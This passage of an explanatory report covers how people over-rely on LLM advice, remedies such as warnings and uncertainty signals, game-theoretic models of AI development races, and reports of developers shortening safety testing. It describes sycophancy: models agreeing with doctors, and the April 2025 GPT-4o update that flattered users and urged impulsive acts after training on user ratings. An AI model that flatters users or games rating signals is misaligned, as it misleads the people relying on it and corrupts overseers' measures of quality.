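A person may also influence the advice an LLM gives. A doctor who types "I think this is a cyst, do you agree?" may get agreement instead of a second opinion. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* therefore suggests recording the doctor's and the model's first judgements separately before sharing a proposed diagnosis, but only as an idea for future research.

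#### Questions that make people check less

Answering an AI's questions can make people less likely to form their own judgement. Zheng and colleagues gave 180 people everyday tasks such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before it answered. Each participant saw three responses, two of which broke a stated requirement. In the smart-lock task, for example, the assistant might ask whether users wanted to install the lock themselves, then follow that preference but miss the one-week installation deadline.

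People who had answered the assistant's questions spent less time reviewing its responses and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They were more likely to accept a mistake on a topic the assistant had asked about. They also felt better understood and more satisfied, though their general trust in the assistant did not change. A developer judging this feature by customer satisfaction would therefore conclude that it worked well.

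Participants could have found every mistake by comparing the response with the instructions on their screen. Before the experiment, 143 of the 180 had said they always or often compare options and check details when using AI in daily life. Zheng and colleagues cite other research in which questions about the AI's reasoning helped people notice flawed claims, so the content of a question probably matters more than whether the AI asks one.

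### Signs of uncertainty and links to evidence

A signal that marks the answers most likely to be wrong would let people check those and accept the rest. Unlike a general warning, it could lead people to accept fewer wrong answers while still accepting most right ones. Its usefulness depends on how well it distinguishes wrong answers from right ones, and LLMs are often confident when they are wrong.

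Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, showed 192 people an LLM's answers to eight difficult medical questions, half of which it had answered wrongly. Participants could search the web or open the links provided before choosing their own answer. The researchers randomly assigned them to see no sign of uncertainty or one of three displays:

- **A score for the whole answer.** The researchers prompted the LLM to rate its own confidence, and a bar showed how uncertain it was.
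- **A score for each argument.** A diagram linked the main claim to arguments for and against it, each with its own score.
- **A mark on each word.** Darker red meant that the model had given the word a lower probability when it wrote the answer.

People who saw marked words agreed with the AI more often than people who were shown no uncertainty. The other two displays did not raise agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. Showing scores for each argument also made people check outside sources less. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

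The marks may have misled people because a word's probability is a poor guide to whether a statement is true. A model can give every word of a common misconception a high probability, and can give "illness" a low probability in a true sentence because "disease" would fit just as well. A reader who sees two red words in a paragraph may conclude that the rest is correct. The researchers wanted to test the methods as they currently work, so they did not select answers with accurate uncertainty scores. More accurate scores could give better results.

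The wording of uncertainty also matters. Villavicencio and colleagues cite research in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

#### Evidence beside the answer

If an AI's confidence is unreliable, people may do better to look at its evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people assess an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. For each claim, participants saw the verdict and a certainty score, and could open two documents the AI had based the verdict on. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty.

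Participants rated the documents as the most useful source of information whether the AI was right or wrong. But they used the documents less often when they had an explanation from the AI, and mostly returned to them when the explanation seemed weak, which is a problem if an explanation is wrong but convincing. People who trusted the AI more relied more on its explanations, while those who trusted it less relied more on the evidence. The people who most needed to check the documents may therefore have been the least likely to do so.

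People given evidence alongside an AI's advice can also end up ignoring the advice. When Warren and colleagues asked participants in early trials whether each claim was true, the participants often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then asked them instead whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, and set a limit of five minutes per claim. Reading the sources may produce good decisions, but an organisation that bought the AI to save reading time would gain little.

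Few people open links that lead to another page. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people relied less on wrong answers when the AI listed its sources, even though they opened any of them only 22–28% of the time. The researchers had vetted those sources, but in ordinary use an unopened link could make a false answer look well supported. In a pilot by Zheng and colleagues, only one of 21 people noticed an error that contradicted the AI's source material, while six noticed that the output broke a requirement in their own instructions.

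### A traffic light for doctors

In a trial posted as a preprint in June 2026, Qazi and colleagues combined a stated accuracy rate with a signal for each case. The 72 doctors, all trained in using LLMs, worked through six written cases and could open a panel with a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had prepared the recommendations in advance so that everyone had the same text. In three cases, the recommendation contained a deliberate, clinically significant error. Similar errors had lowered doctors' scores by about 14 points in the researchers' earlier trial.

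Doctors in the control group saw only the recommendation. For the others, the panel showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, with a numerical rating of the recommendation and a coloured light below it. According to the trial registration by Qazi and colleagues, the rating was the average confidence in the recommendation across three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1). The light was red if this average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green only if it reached 100%, and orange in between.

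Reviewers who did not know which group a doctor was in then scored the answers. The clinical-trials website Syfrah (2026) lists the scoring rules, which gave 18 points for the best leading diagnosis and nine for a reasonable one. Doctors could also earn a point for each plausible diagnosis, each correct finding for or against it, and each suitable next step.

Doctors with the added signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The signals probably helped, but the benefit could be anywhere from very small to about as large as the harm in the earlier trial. Because the doctors got both signals together, the trial cannot show how much each contributed.

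#### What the average leaves open

The abstract gives one result for all six cases, without separating sound recommendations from flawed ones. A gain of 7.6 points could mean doctors scored 15.2 points higher on the flawed cases and no differently on the sound ones. It could also mean they gained 20 points on the flawed cases and lost 4.8 on the sound ones because the light made them doubt good advice.

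Both possibilities give the same average score when half of the recommendations are flawed. But in a clinic where only one in ten is flawed, the average would rise by about 1.5 points in the first case and fall by about 2.3 in the second. The researchers plan to release the data when the article is published, which would let others calculate the split.

#### When the models share an error

The signals gave doctors new information, in the form of assessments from three more LLMs, so their value depends on whether those LLMs can detect ChatGPT's mistakes. Qazi and colleagues call the signals a behavioural nudge, but that term usually means a change in how a choice is presented.

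Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80% and it recommends treatment for the wrong infection. If GPT-5.1 rates the recommendation at 95% and the other two models rate it at 30%, the average is about 52% and the light is red. If all three share the error and give 95%, the light is orange, as it would be for a correct recommendation with the same ratings. If all three give 100%, the light is green, and the doctor has more reason to accept the mistake than if there were no light.

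Adding more models helps only if they make different mistakes. If three models each miss 20% of errors independently, less than 1% of errors will get past all three, but if they all miss the same errors, 20% still will.

The trial probably made the light look more useful than it would be in practice. When a researcher inserts a mistake into a recommendation, the result may contradict the answer the rating models would have given, which makes it easy for them to flag. A mistake that ChatGPT-5.1 makes on its own is harder to catch, because GPT-5.1 is one of the raters and may well repeat it. The other two raters come from different companies, but they could share the mistake if they were trained on similar sources. A better test would use errors that ChatGPT had made itself and report how often the light was red, orange or green.

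### How strong is the evidence for each remedy?

The remedies with the clearest benefits gave people information about the particular case or made the answer easy to check. The table compares the evidence on whether each remedy helped people reject bad advice and whether they still used good advice.

| Remedy | Effect on accepting wrong advice | Effect on using right advice | Main weakness of the evidence |
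|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | Errors fell from about 30% to 17% in Vicente and Matute's Experiment 2 | No visible loss | Participants could easily do the task alone |
| Explanations | Mixed | Mixed | Results depend on whether the explanation helps people check |
| Deciding first | Lower in Buçinca and colleagues' study | Could fall if people overrate their own answer | Little evidence on the time it costs |
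| Marking uncertain words | Agreement with the AI rose overall | Agreement with the AI rose overall | No reliable change in accuracy |
| Evidence beside the answer | Lower in an earlier study of listed sources | Unclear | People may not read it, or may read it instead of using the AI |
| Accuracy rate and traffic light | Scores rose by 7.6 points over all cases | Not reported separately | Planted errors in half of the cases |

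The traffic-light trial provides the most direct evidence for medicine, because it randomly assigned doctors and measured the quality of their diagnoses. The evidence for warnings comes from more people and more than one experiment, but from a much easier task. A warning is a reasonable, cheap first step for a firm whose staff can check the answers themselves. Staff who can't check them need a signal that separates good answers from bad ones.

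These experiments were too short to show how long the benefits last. The doctors worked for about 75 minutes, Vicente and Matute's online participants for about 14 and Zheng and colleagues' for about 17. Someone who sees the same warning every morning may stop reading it, and a doctor who keeps seeing an orange light on sound advice may learn to ignore it. *Scaling Nudges* (2025), which covers behavioural programmes in general rather than AI, notes that programmes that work in a first trial often have weaker effects when extended to more people.

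A hospital could test for this by giving the light to a randomly chosen half of its doctors for six months. Specialists would then re-examine a random sample of cases from both groups, including cases where the doctor and the AI agreed. If they looked only at disagreements and complaints, they would miss the wrong answers that doctors had accepted.

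## Why would competing companies release systems before testing is finished?

A company has a financial reason to release a system before testing is finished if it expects another week of testing to cost more than it saves. Competition raises that cost because customers may sign up with a rival in the meantime. If most of the harm from a defect would fall on other people, the company saves little by finding it.

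### When a firm stops testing

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a firm has built a system that may contain one serious defect. The chance that the defect remains after *t* weeks of testing is p0 × e^(−λt), where p0 is the chance at the start and λ measures how fast testing finds and removes it. A release with the defect does harm H, and the firm bears a share σ of that harm through lost customers, compensation or fines. Each week of delay costs the firm k. Its expected cost is

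kt + σH × p0 × e^(−λt)

Waiting adds to the first part and shrinks the second. The total is lowest at

t* = (1/λ) ln(λσp0H/k)

or at zero weeks if that is negative. In the table, λ is 0.2, so each week of testing removes about 18% of the remaining risk. The starting chance of a defect is 50%, and the harm is $100 million.

| Situation | Weekly cost of delay | Firm's share of the harm | Weeks of testing | Chance the defect remains |
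|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure from rivals | $1 million | 100% | 11.5 | 5% |
| Rivals double the cost of delay | $2 million | 100% | 8 | 10% |
| The firm also bears less of the harm | $2 million | 30% | 2 | 33% |

The firm in the last row has compared its own costs correctly, and a manager who insisted on 11.5 weeks would lose the firm money.

Whether the shorter tests hurt everyone else depends on what makes up the extra cost of delay. If it is sales lost to a rival with an equally good product, customers lose nothing when the firm delays. Releasing after 8 weeks instead of 11.5 then saves about $3.5 million in real costs but adds $5 million in expected harm. Releasing after 2 weeks instead of 8 saves another $6 million but adds another $23 million in expected harm.

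At the firm's best stopping time, the remaining risk is k/(λσH), which does not depend on p0, the starting chance of a defect. A firm whose system starts with a 25% chance of a defect will therefore test for 8 weeks instead of 11.5 and still leave a 5% chance. Better engineering before the tests lets the firm release earlier but does not reduce the risk to customers.

The firm also has to guess p0, the starting chance. If it guesses 20% when the true figure is 50%, it stops testing after 7 weeks and leaves a 12.5% chance.

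Weaker tests can lead a firm to test for longer or to skip testing altogether. If testing works half as fast (λ = 0.1), the firm in the first row tests for longer, about 16 weeks, and leaves a 10% chance. The firm in the last row releases at once, because a week of testing now reduces the risk too little to justify the delay. This matters for current AI, which has become harder to test reliably before release.

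### A race with one prize

The illustration assumes pressure from rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how rivals create that pressure for one another in a race to build the first very powerful AI. In this race, a disaster would be as bad for the other teams as for the team that caused it.

In their model, *n* teams compete. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

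Armstrong and colleagues looked for the equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone. The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose all teams have safety level *s* and one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut only adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

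s = μ/(en)

and teams choose complete safety if this is 1 or more. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. A larger μ means more safety, because skill then decides most of the race and a team gains little by cutting corners.

The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1, calculated from the formulas Armstrong and colleagues derived for three levels of information.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
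|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Information about teams' capabilities raises the danger because it gives some teams a reason to take more risk. A team that learns it is weak can win only by cutting safety. A leader that sees a close rival has to cut its own safety until the rival no longer gains by cutting further. Without this information, neither has a reason to take more risk than the other teams.

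There are exceptions. In the rows with enmity of 0.5, the race is safer when everyone's capability is public than when each team knows only its own. Extra teams can also reduce the risk if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

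The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows the values of μ or e for a real industry. The model also leaves out customers, courts and second chances. A company that releases a chatbot three months after its rival still has a business, and it loses much less by waiting than it would in a race where the winner takes everything.

### When rivals have reason to hold back

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, asked when companies in such a race would keep up their spending on safety. They treated the problem as a choice between cooperating (developing responsibly) and defecting (cutting safety to move faster), where each company's result depends on what the other does.

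Suppose two companies each gain 4 if both test properly and 2 if both rush. If only one rushes, it gains 5 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each company gains more by rushing whatever its rival does, yet both gain more if neither rushes than if both do.

Now suppose that customers and courts punish the company that rushes alone, so that it gains 3 instead of 5. A company that thinks its rival will test with probability *p* should test too if

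4p + 0 × (1 − p) > 3p + 2 × (1 − p)

This holds when *p* is above two-thirds. If a company that tests alone also loses less, getting 1 instead of 0, *p* only has to be above one-half. Neither change makes testing the best choice regardless of what the rival does, but each makes it easier for two companies to trust each other enough to test.

Askell and colleagues name five factors that favour cooperation, and the example has all five: confidence that the other side will cooperate, a large gain if both cooperate, a small loss from cooperating alone, a small gain from defecting alone, and a bad outcome if both defect. Repeated dealings also help, because a company that rushes this year can expect its rival to rush next year. Companies that promise to test properly can still compete on price and quality, so the promise need not hurt customers.

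They also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot from being early, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and the market already make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause. In the release illustration, this would correspond to a higher σ.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether the prisoner's dilemma is the right starting point, arguing that racing is not in a competitor's own interest, partly because it makes the opponent more likely to race. If so, a company gains little, or only briefly, from rushing alone, and companies that act as though they were in a prisoner's dilemma may start the race they fear.

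#### Watching a rival stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance a technology until they choose to stop for good. Every advance by the leader risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point where the profit from pulling ahead of a rival that has stopped no longer justifies the risk. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

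Racing until disaster can become an equilibrium if firms take a long time to notice that a rival has stopped, because a firm that stops loses ground for too long before the other responds. The same happens if each firm thinks its rival is probably the type that never stops. Faster detection does not always help, because it also means a firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' result about information. In their model, teams learn how capable their rivals are and choose how much risk to take based on that. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn what their rivals have done, so they can hold back when their rivals do. A rule requiring companies to disclose unfinished tests or a postponed launch might therefore help where a published ranking of their unreleased models by capability would not.

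*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety. Suppose two firms' profits would each grow by 10% a year at full speed, and by 5% if they kept level with safety. If the risk of disaster is constant once they are ahead of safety, they are jointly better off at the slower pace when that risk is more than 5% a year. But a firm that speeds up alone gains more than the extra 5%, because its rival stays behind.

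Firms race when the risk is low and keep to a slower pace out of self-interest when it is high. In between, either can happen. Faster progress on safety and more patient firms favour the slower pace. Hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, since a firm can build up a lead before its rival can react.

Both papers concern disasters that wipe out the firms themselves. Most defects in released systems harm the company that made them far less. A chatbot that gives tenants wrong advice about housing benefit harms the tenants, and its maker may not even hear of it. The restraint that Fudenberg and Koh derive from self-interest therefore offers little protection against ordinary premature deployment.

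### What people did in an experimental race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race game online in pairs. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of ending it. The player in front at the end won 100 units of experimental money, and tied players split the prize.

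A player who won after choosing Unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all earnings, depending on the version of the game. A winner who chose it in half of the rounds faced half that risk.

Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. People's general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either.

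The rules may explain the first result, because they made a little unsafe play pay well in both versions. In a nine-round race, the average length, a player who always chooses Safe against a rival who does the same earns 59 units, including half of the prize. Choosing Unsafe once is enough to win the whole prize, and in the 90% version it carries only a 10% risk of losing everything. That raises expected earnings to about 99 units, compared with 103 in the 60% version.

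People did respond to each other. Among players who were level with their rival and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just done so. The analysis was exploratory, and a player's earlier moves may have influenced the rival's, so it does not prove that one unsafe choice caused the next. But the pattern is what one would expect if safety depends on trust.

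The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often, but this result was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate was that those who were ahead chose Unsafe more often.

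Every participant had a competitor, so Fernández Domingos and Han could not test whether competition itself makes people act less safely. Participants also put only themselves at risk, whereas a company that releases a faulty system puts its customers at risk. A better test would vary the number of rivals and the share of the harm that falls on bystanders.

### The case for releasing early

Delay can also harm people. At the detection rates in the Swedish breast-screening trial, a programme that screens 100,000 women a year would find about 140 fewer cancers at screening if it waited a year to adopt AI support. A company usually collects only part of what its product is worth to users, so it may have too little reason to release quickly. In the release illustration, if each week of delay costs society $3 million, the best testing time for society is 6 weeks, with a 15% chance that the defect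 remains. A firm that loses only $1 million a week and bears all of the harm would test for almost twice as long.

Some failures appear only when a system is in use. Testers can check whether an AI tutor gives right answers, but they cannot easily find out in a laboratory whether a million pupils will stop doing their own homework, and running the same tests for longer would not help.

Market pressure may partly substitute for regulation. A company that could damage its reputation, lose customers or be sued by them has reason to fix a bad product quickly or not release it. In some markets, being early is also less valuable than it seems, because later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Askell and colleagues cite work suggesting that the advantages of entering later often outweigh those of going first, and they present their own analysis as one of the more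 pessimistic scenarios.

These arguments are good when a system probably works, its failures are visible, and the people it harms are its customers. The benefit of early release must be multiplied by the chance that the system delivers it, and in the Swedish programme the benefit was known only because somebody ran the trial. Customers can punish bad output only if they notice it, and Zheng and colleagues' participants were more satisfied with the version of the assistant whose mistakes they accepted more often. Askell and colleagues add that much of the harm from AI may fall on people who never bought it, such as defendants whom a court assesses with a biased tool, and that a large enough disaster would exceed any company's ability to pay.

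### Learning before release or after it

Whether to wait depends on how people discover harm and whether they can undo it. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) studied an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, and some sectors that adopted it will then be unable to switch back.

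A sector should adopt a technology when the extra output today exceeds the expected loss from being unable to reverse the adoption. That loss is the current chance of a disaster, times the chance that the sector cannot reverse, times what it would lose in that case. If every sector could always reverse, there would be no reason to wait.

Waiting helps because each year without a disaster is evidence that none is coming. Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, and that if it is, the danger has a 10% chance of becoming apparent each year. After ten years with no sign of danger, they should think there is about an 8% chance that the technology is dangerous. Adoption should therefore start in the sectors where the damage would be smallest and spread from there.

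In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. They assume that harm grows with the technology's power, so the damage each year is greater if a sector gets stuck with a fast-improving technology. The future gains are also so large that a short delay reduces their value only a little. Firms that bear only part of the harm adopt the technology too fast and may start in the wrong sectors. For example, a social media company might profit from AI-generated disinformation that does great damage to everyone else.

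The argument for waiting relies on Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that society learns about the danger as time passes, however few people use the technology. Gans (2024) disputes this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. Gans calls this kind of learning "lab learning" and compares it with "learning by doing", in which society discovers harm only if people use the system.

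His model has two periods. Suppose an AI system brings a benefit of 1 per period and has a 35% chance of also doing harm of 4 per period. Results in the second period count 0.9 times as much as those in the first. Using the system for one period has an expected value of 1 − 0.35 × 4 = −0.4. But if full use in the first period reveals any harm, and people can then withdraw the system, they keep it only if it is safe. The second period then adds 0.9 × 0.65 × 1 = 0.585, so the total is about 0.19, and early adoption is worth its expected first-period loss because it shows people whether the system is safe.

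In this example, not adopting the system is better if people cannot withdraw it. Waiting might be better still if a laboratory could find the harm. If the laboratory detects 80% of such harms, waiting for one period is worth about 0.40, twice as much as adopting early. Waiting and adopting early are worth the same if it detects about 58%.

Gans summarises how the chance to learn should change adoption in the first period. Here, an optimist expects the benefits to exceed the harm, and a pessimist expects the reverse.

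| | People learn only through use | People learn in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| They can withdraw the system | Adopt faster | No change |
| They cannot withdraw it | Optimists slow down, and pessimists may try some use | Optimists slow down, and pessimists do not change |

Few real systems fit wholly in one cell. A company can withdraw a chatbot in an afternoon, but a patient may already have acted on its wrong diagnosis. Once a company has published a model for anyone to download, it cannot get the copies back. Testers can find many defects before release but will miss others. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* therefore recommends small experiments, while the damage can still be limited, rather than a general pause.

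Releasing to only a few customers at first can reduce the expected harm considerably. The firm that stops testing after 2 weeks has a 33% chance of releasing a defective system, so its expected harm is $33 million if it releases to everyone. If it releases to 5% of its customers, and harm is proportional to their number, the expected harm is less than $2 million. Meanwhile, it can keep testing and learn from the customers who have the system.

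But people learn about harm from using a system only if somebody notices it. In Gans's example, full use always reveals the harm. If it did so less than about 80% of the time, people would too often keep a harmful system for the second period, and early adoption would be worse than never adopting. People who accept most wrong answers, as many did in the experiments with planted errors, are poor at noticing such harm. A company that plans to learn from its first customers would have to check a sample of the system's outputs itself, including those nobody complained about.

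## Have AI developers cut testing short to release sooner?

OpenAI probably gave some of its newer models much less safety testing than it gave GPT-4. Competition is a likely reason, although OpenAI gives a technical one. There is little public evidence that OpenAI missed a particular defect because of the shorter testing. Each claim needs its own evidence, because faster tools may shorten testing, and a defect can survive months of tests designed to find other problems.

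### From six months to a few days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com, says the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One current tester said OpenAI should be getting more cautious, not less. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) gives the same account. All three articles repeat the Financial Times's reporting, so they add no independent evidence.

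Eight people is a fair number for a report of this kind, and a fall from six months to a few days is too large to be explained by faulty memory. But GPT-4 may be a misleading comparison because it was a new generation of model, while many later releases improve an existing one. A fairer comparison would consider each release's testing time relative to how much the model had changed.

Four days after the report, OpenAI published a new version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on AI abilities that could cause severe harm. A spokesperson pointed to this document when a journalist asked about the shorter testing. In it, OpenAI explains that it can now improve models more often, sometimes without much new training, and therefore needs tests that can keep up. The company's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes a growing set of automated tests, with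 slower "deep dives" by experts to confirm that the automated tests measure the right things. Neither document gives testing times, so they neither confirm nor refute the newspaper's figures.

Automation could make up for lost time in some tests. In the previous section's illustration of when a firm stops testing, the remaining risk depends on the number of weeks of testing multiplied by the speed at which tests find defects. A company that cuts testing from 26 weeks to one therefore keeps the risk the same only if its tests find defects 26 times as fast. That is plausible for exam questions that a computer can ask and mark overnight, but not for a study in which volunteers spend weeks in a laboratory to see whether a model helps them with a difficult procedure.

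OpenAI's framework does not require a deep dive for every model. If a model's automated test scores stay below levels the company has set in advance, its internal safety group may conclude that the model is not dangerous enough to need one. The shorter process therefore relies heavily on having the right automated tests.

The version history of the safety policy of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes a 2024 review of the company's compliance (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that the extra time had given its staff a fuller picture of what the model could do. It then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. The deadline came from Anthropic's own policy, not from competition with rivals.

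#### Was competition the reason?

City AM connects OpenAI's shorter tests to its race with Google, Meta and xAI. OpenAI's explanation is compatible with this, because better methods allow a company to release models more often but do not require it to. Without rivals, OpenAI could have kept its old testing times and released fewer models.

This makes competition a likely cause, but that is an inference from the company's situation. Stronger evidence would be a record of managers ending a test early because a rival was about to launch. It would also help to compare how long developers test when a rival is about to launch with how long they test when none is, but developers do not publish the necessary dates.

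Missing safety documents are even weaker evidence that developers cut testing short. In spring 2025, TechCrunch reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and limits. Google called the release experimental, said it had already tested the model, and published the card about three weeks after the launch. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, saying it did not need one because the model was not among its most advanced.

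A company can finish its tests on time and write them up late, so neither case shows that testing was cut short. But customers had to decide whether to use the models before they could read the test results.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

The best-documented case of a developer releasing a faulty model is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025, and by 27 April it could see that something was wrong. The model had become sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

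OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the likely cause. During part of training, the developer scores a model's responses and adjusts the model to produce more of those that score well. For this update, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks the ratings and other changes together weakened the part of the score that had kept flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

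The table shows which checks OpenAI made before the launch.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the launch |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |
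| Hands-on use by experts | How the model behaved in conversation | Some experts felt that it was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | Not part of the launch process | No result |

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly check for sycophancy. Some of the expert testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers, and it launched the update because users in the trial had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

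More weeks of the same tests would probably not have changed the result. If 55% of people in a trial prefer the new model, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 people and about 0.3 with 100,000. The larger trial gives a more precise figure but still does not show whether people prefer the model because it flatters them.

The trial was also a poor check on this training method, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' ratings and then judged the result by similar ratings. If users rate flattery highly, the training will produce more of it, and the higher ratings in the trial will look like an improvement.

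Time could still have mattered when the experts said that the model felt off, because OpenAI could have held the update back for a week or two to find out why. OpenAI does not mention a deadline or a rival in its account, but a company may find it easier to admit to a missing test than to haste. The evidence therefore supports only the narrower claim that the launch was premature, because many people were using ChatGPT for personal advice and OpenAI had no test of whether the new version would simply agree with them. Whether shortened testing contributed is unknown.

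OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and treat problems such as unreliability or deception as reasons to block a release even when a model's metrics are good. Its Preparedness Framework would have been little help, because a model that flatters millions of people would not have triggered the framework's strictest rules. The framework concerns harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and the areas it tracks most closely are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the April version no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk.

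### What developers promise if rivals are less careful

The same framework lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

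OpenAI's reason is that a careless rival would limit how much OpenAI's safeguards could achieve. Refusing to give dangerous help prevents less harm if people can get it elsewhere, but it usually still prevents some. Suppose OpenAI's model refuses 95% of requests for help with a weapon, and a rival releases a model that refuses only 40%. One hundred people each ask OpenAI's model once, and everyone it refuses then asks the rival's model once. Five people get help from OpenAI's model and 57 from the rival's, for a total of 62. If OpenAI lowers its refusal rate to 45%, which is still higher than the rival's, 55 people get help from its model and 27 from the rival's, for a total of 82.

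If only half of those refused turn to the rival, the total rises from about 34 to about 69. The condition about overall risk, read strictly, would forbid the change in both cases. But OpenAI itself decides whether an increase is meaningful, and the requirement to stay ahead of the rival barely limits OpenAI if the rival is very careless.

The clause covers safeguards, not testing time, so it does not let OpenAI skip a test because a rival has skipped one. Its existence is also not evidence that OpenAI has used it. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the new framework appeared shortly after the reports of shorter testing, but the timing does not show that the two are connected. When OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on legal requirements in May 2026, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the basis of its approach to the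 most serious risks.

#### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its first safety policy, published in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of risk, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic replaced this commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to meet the industry standard on its own.

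The policy describes the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which no company can get a good result by acting alone. If one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, they would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that commitments by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic says in the policy that the situation it fears had not yet arisen.

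In a post about the new version, Anthropic (2026) gives further reasons that have less to do with competition. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a risk threshold, so a pause that depended on crossing one was hard to apply. Governments had been slow to act on AI safety. Some of the protections in the old policy, such as security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for any company to provide alone.

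Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases. The first two rows of the table apply to models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. The last row follows from what the other commitments leave out.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
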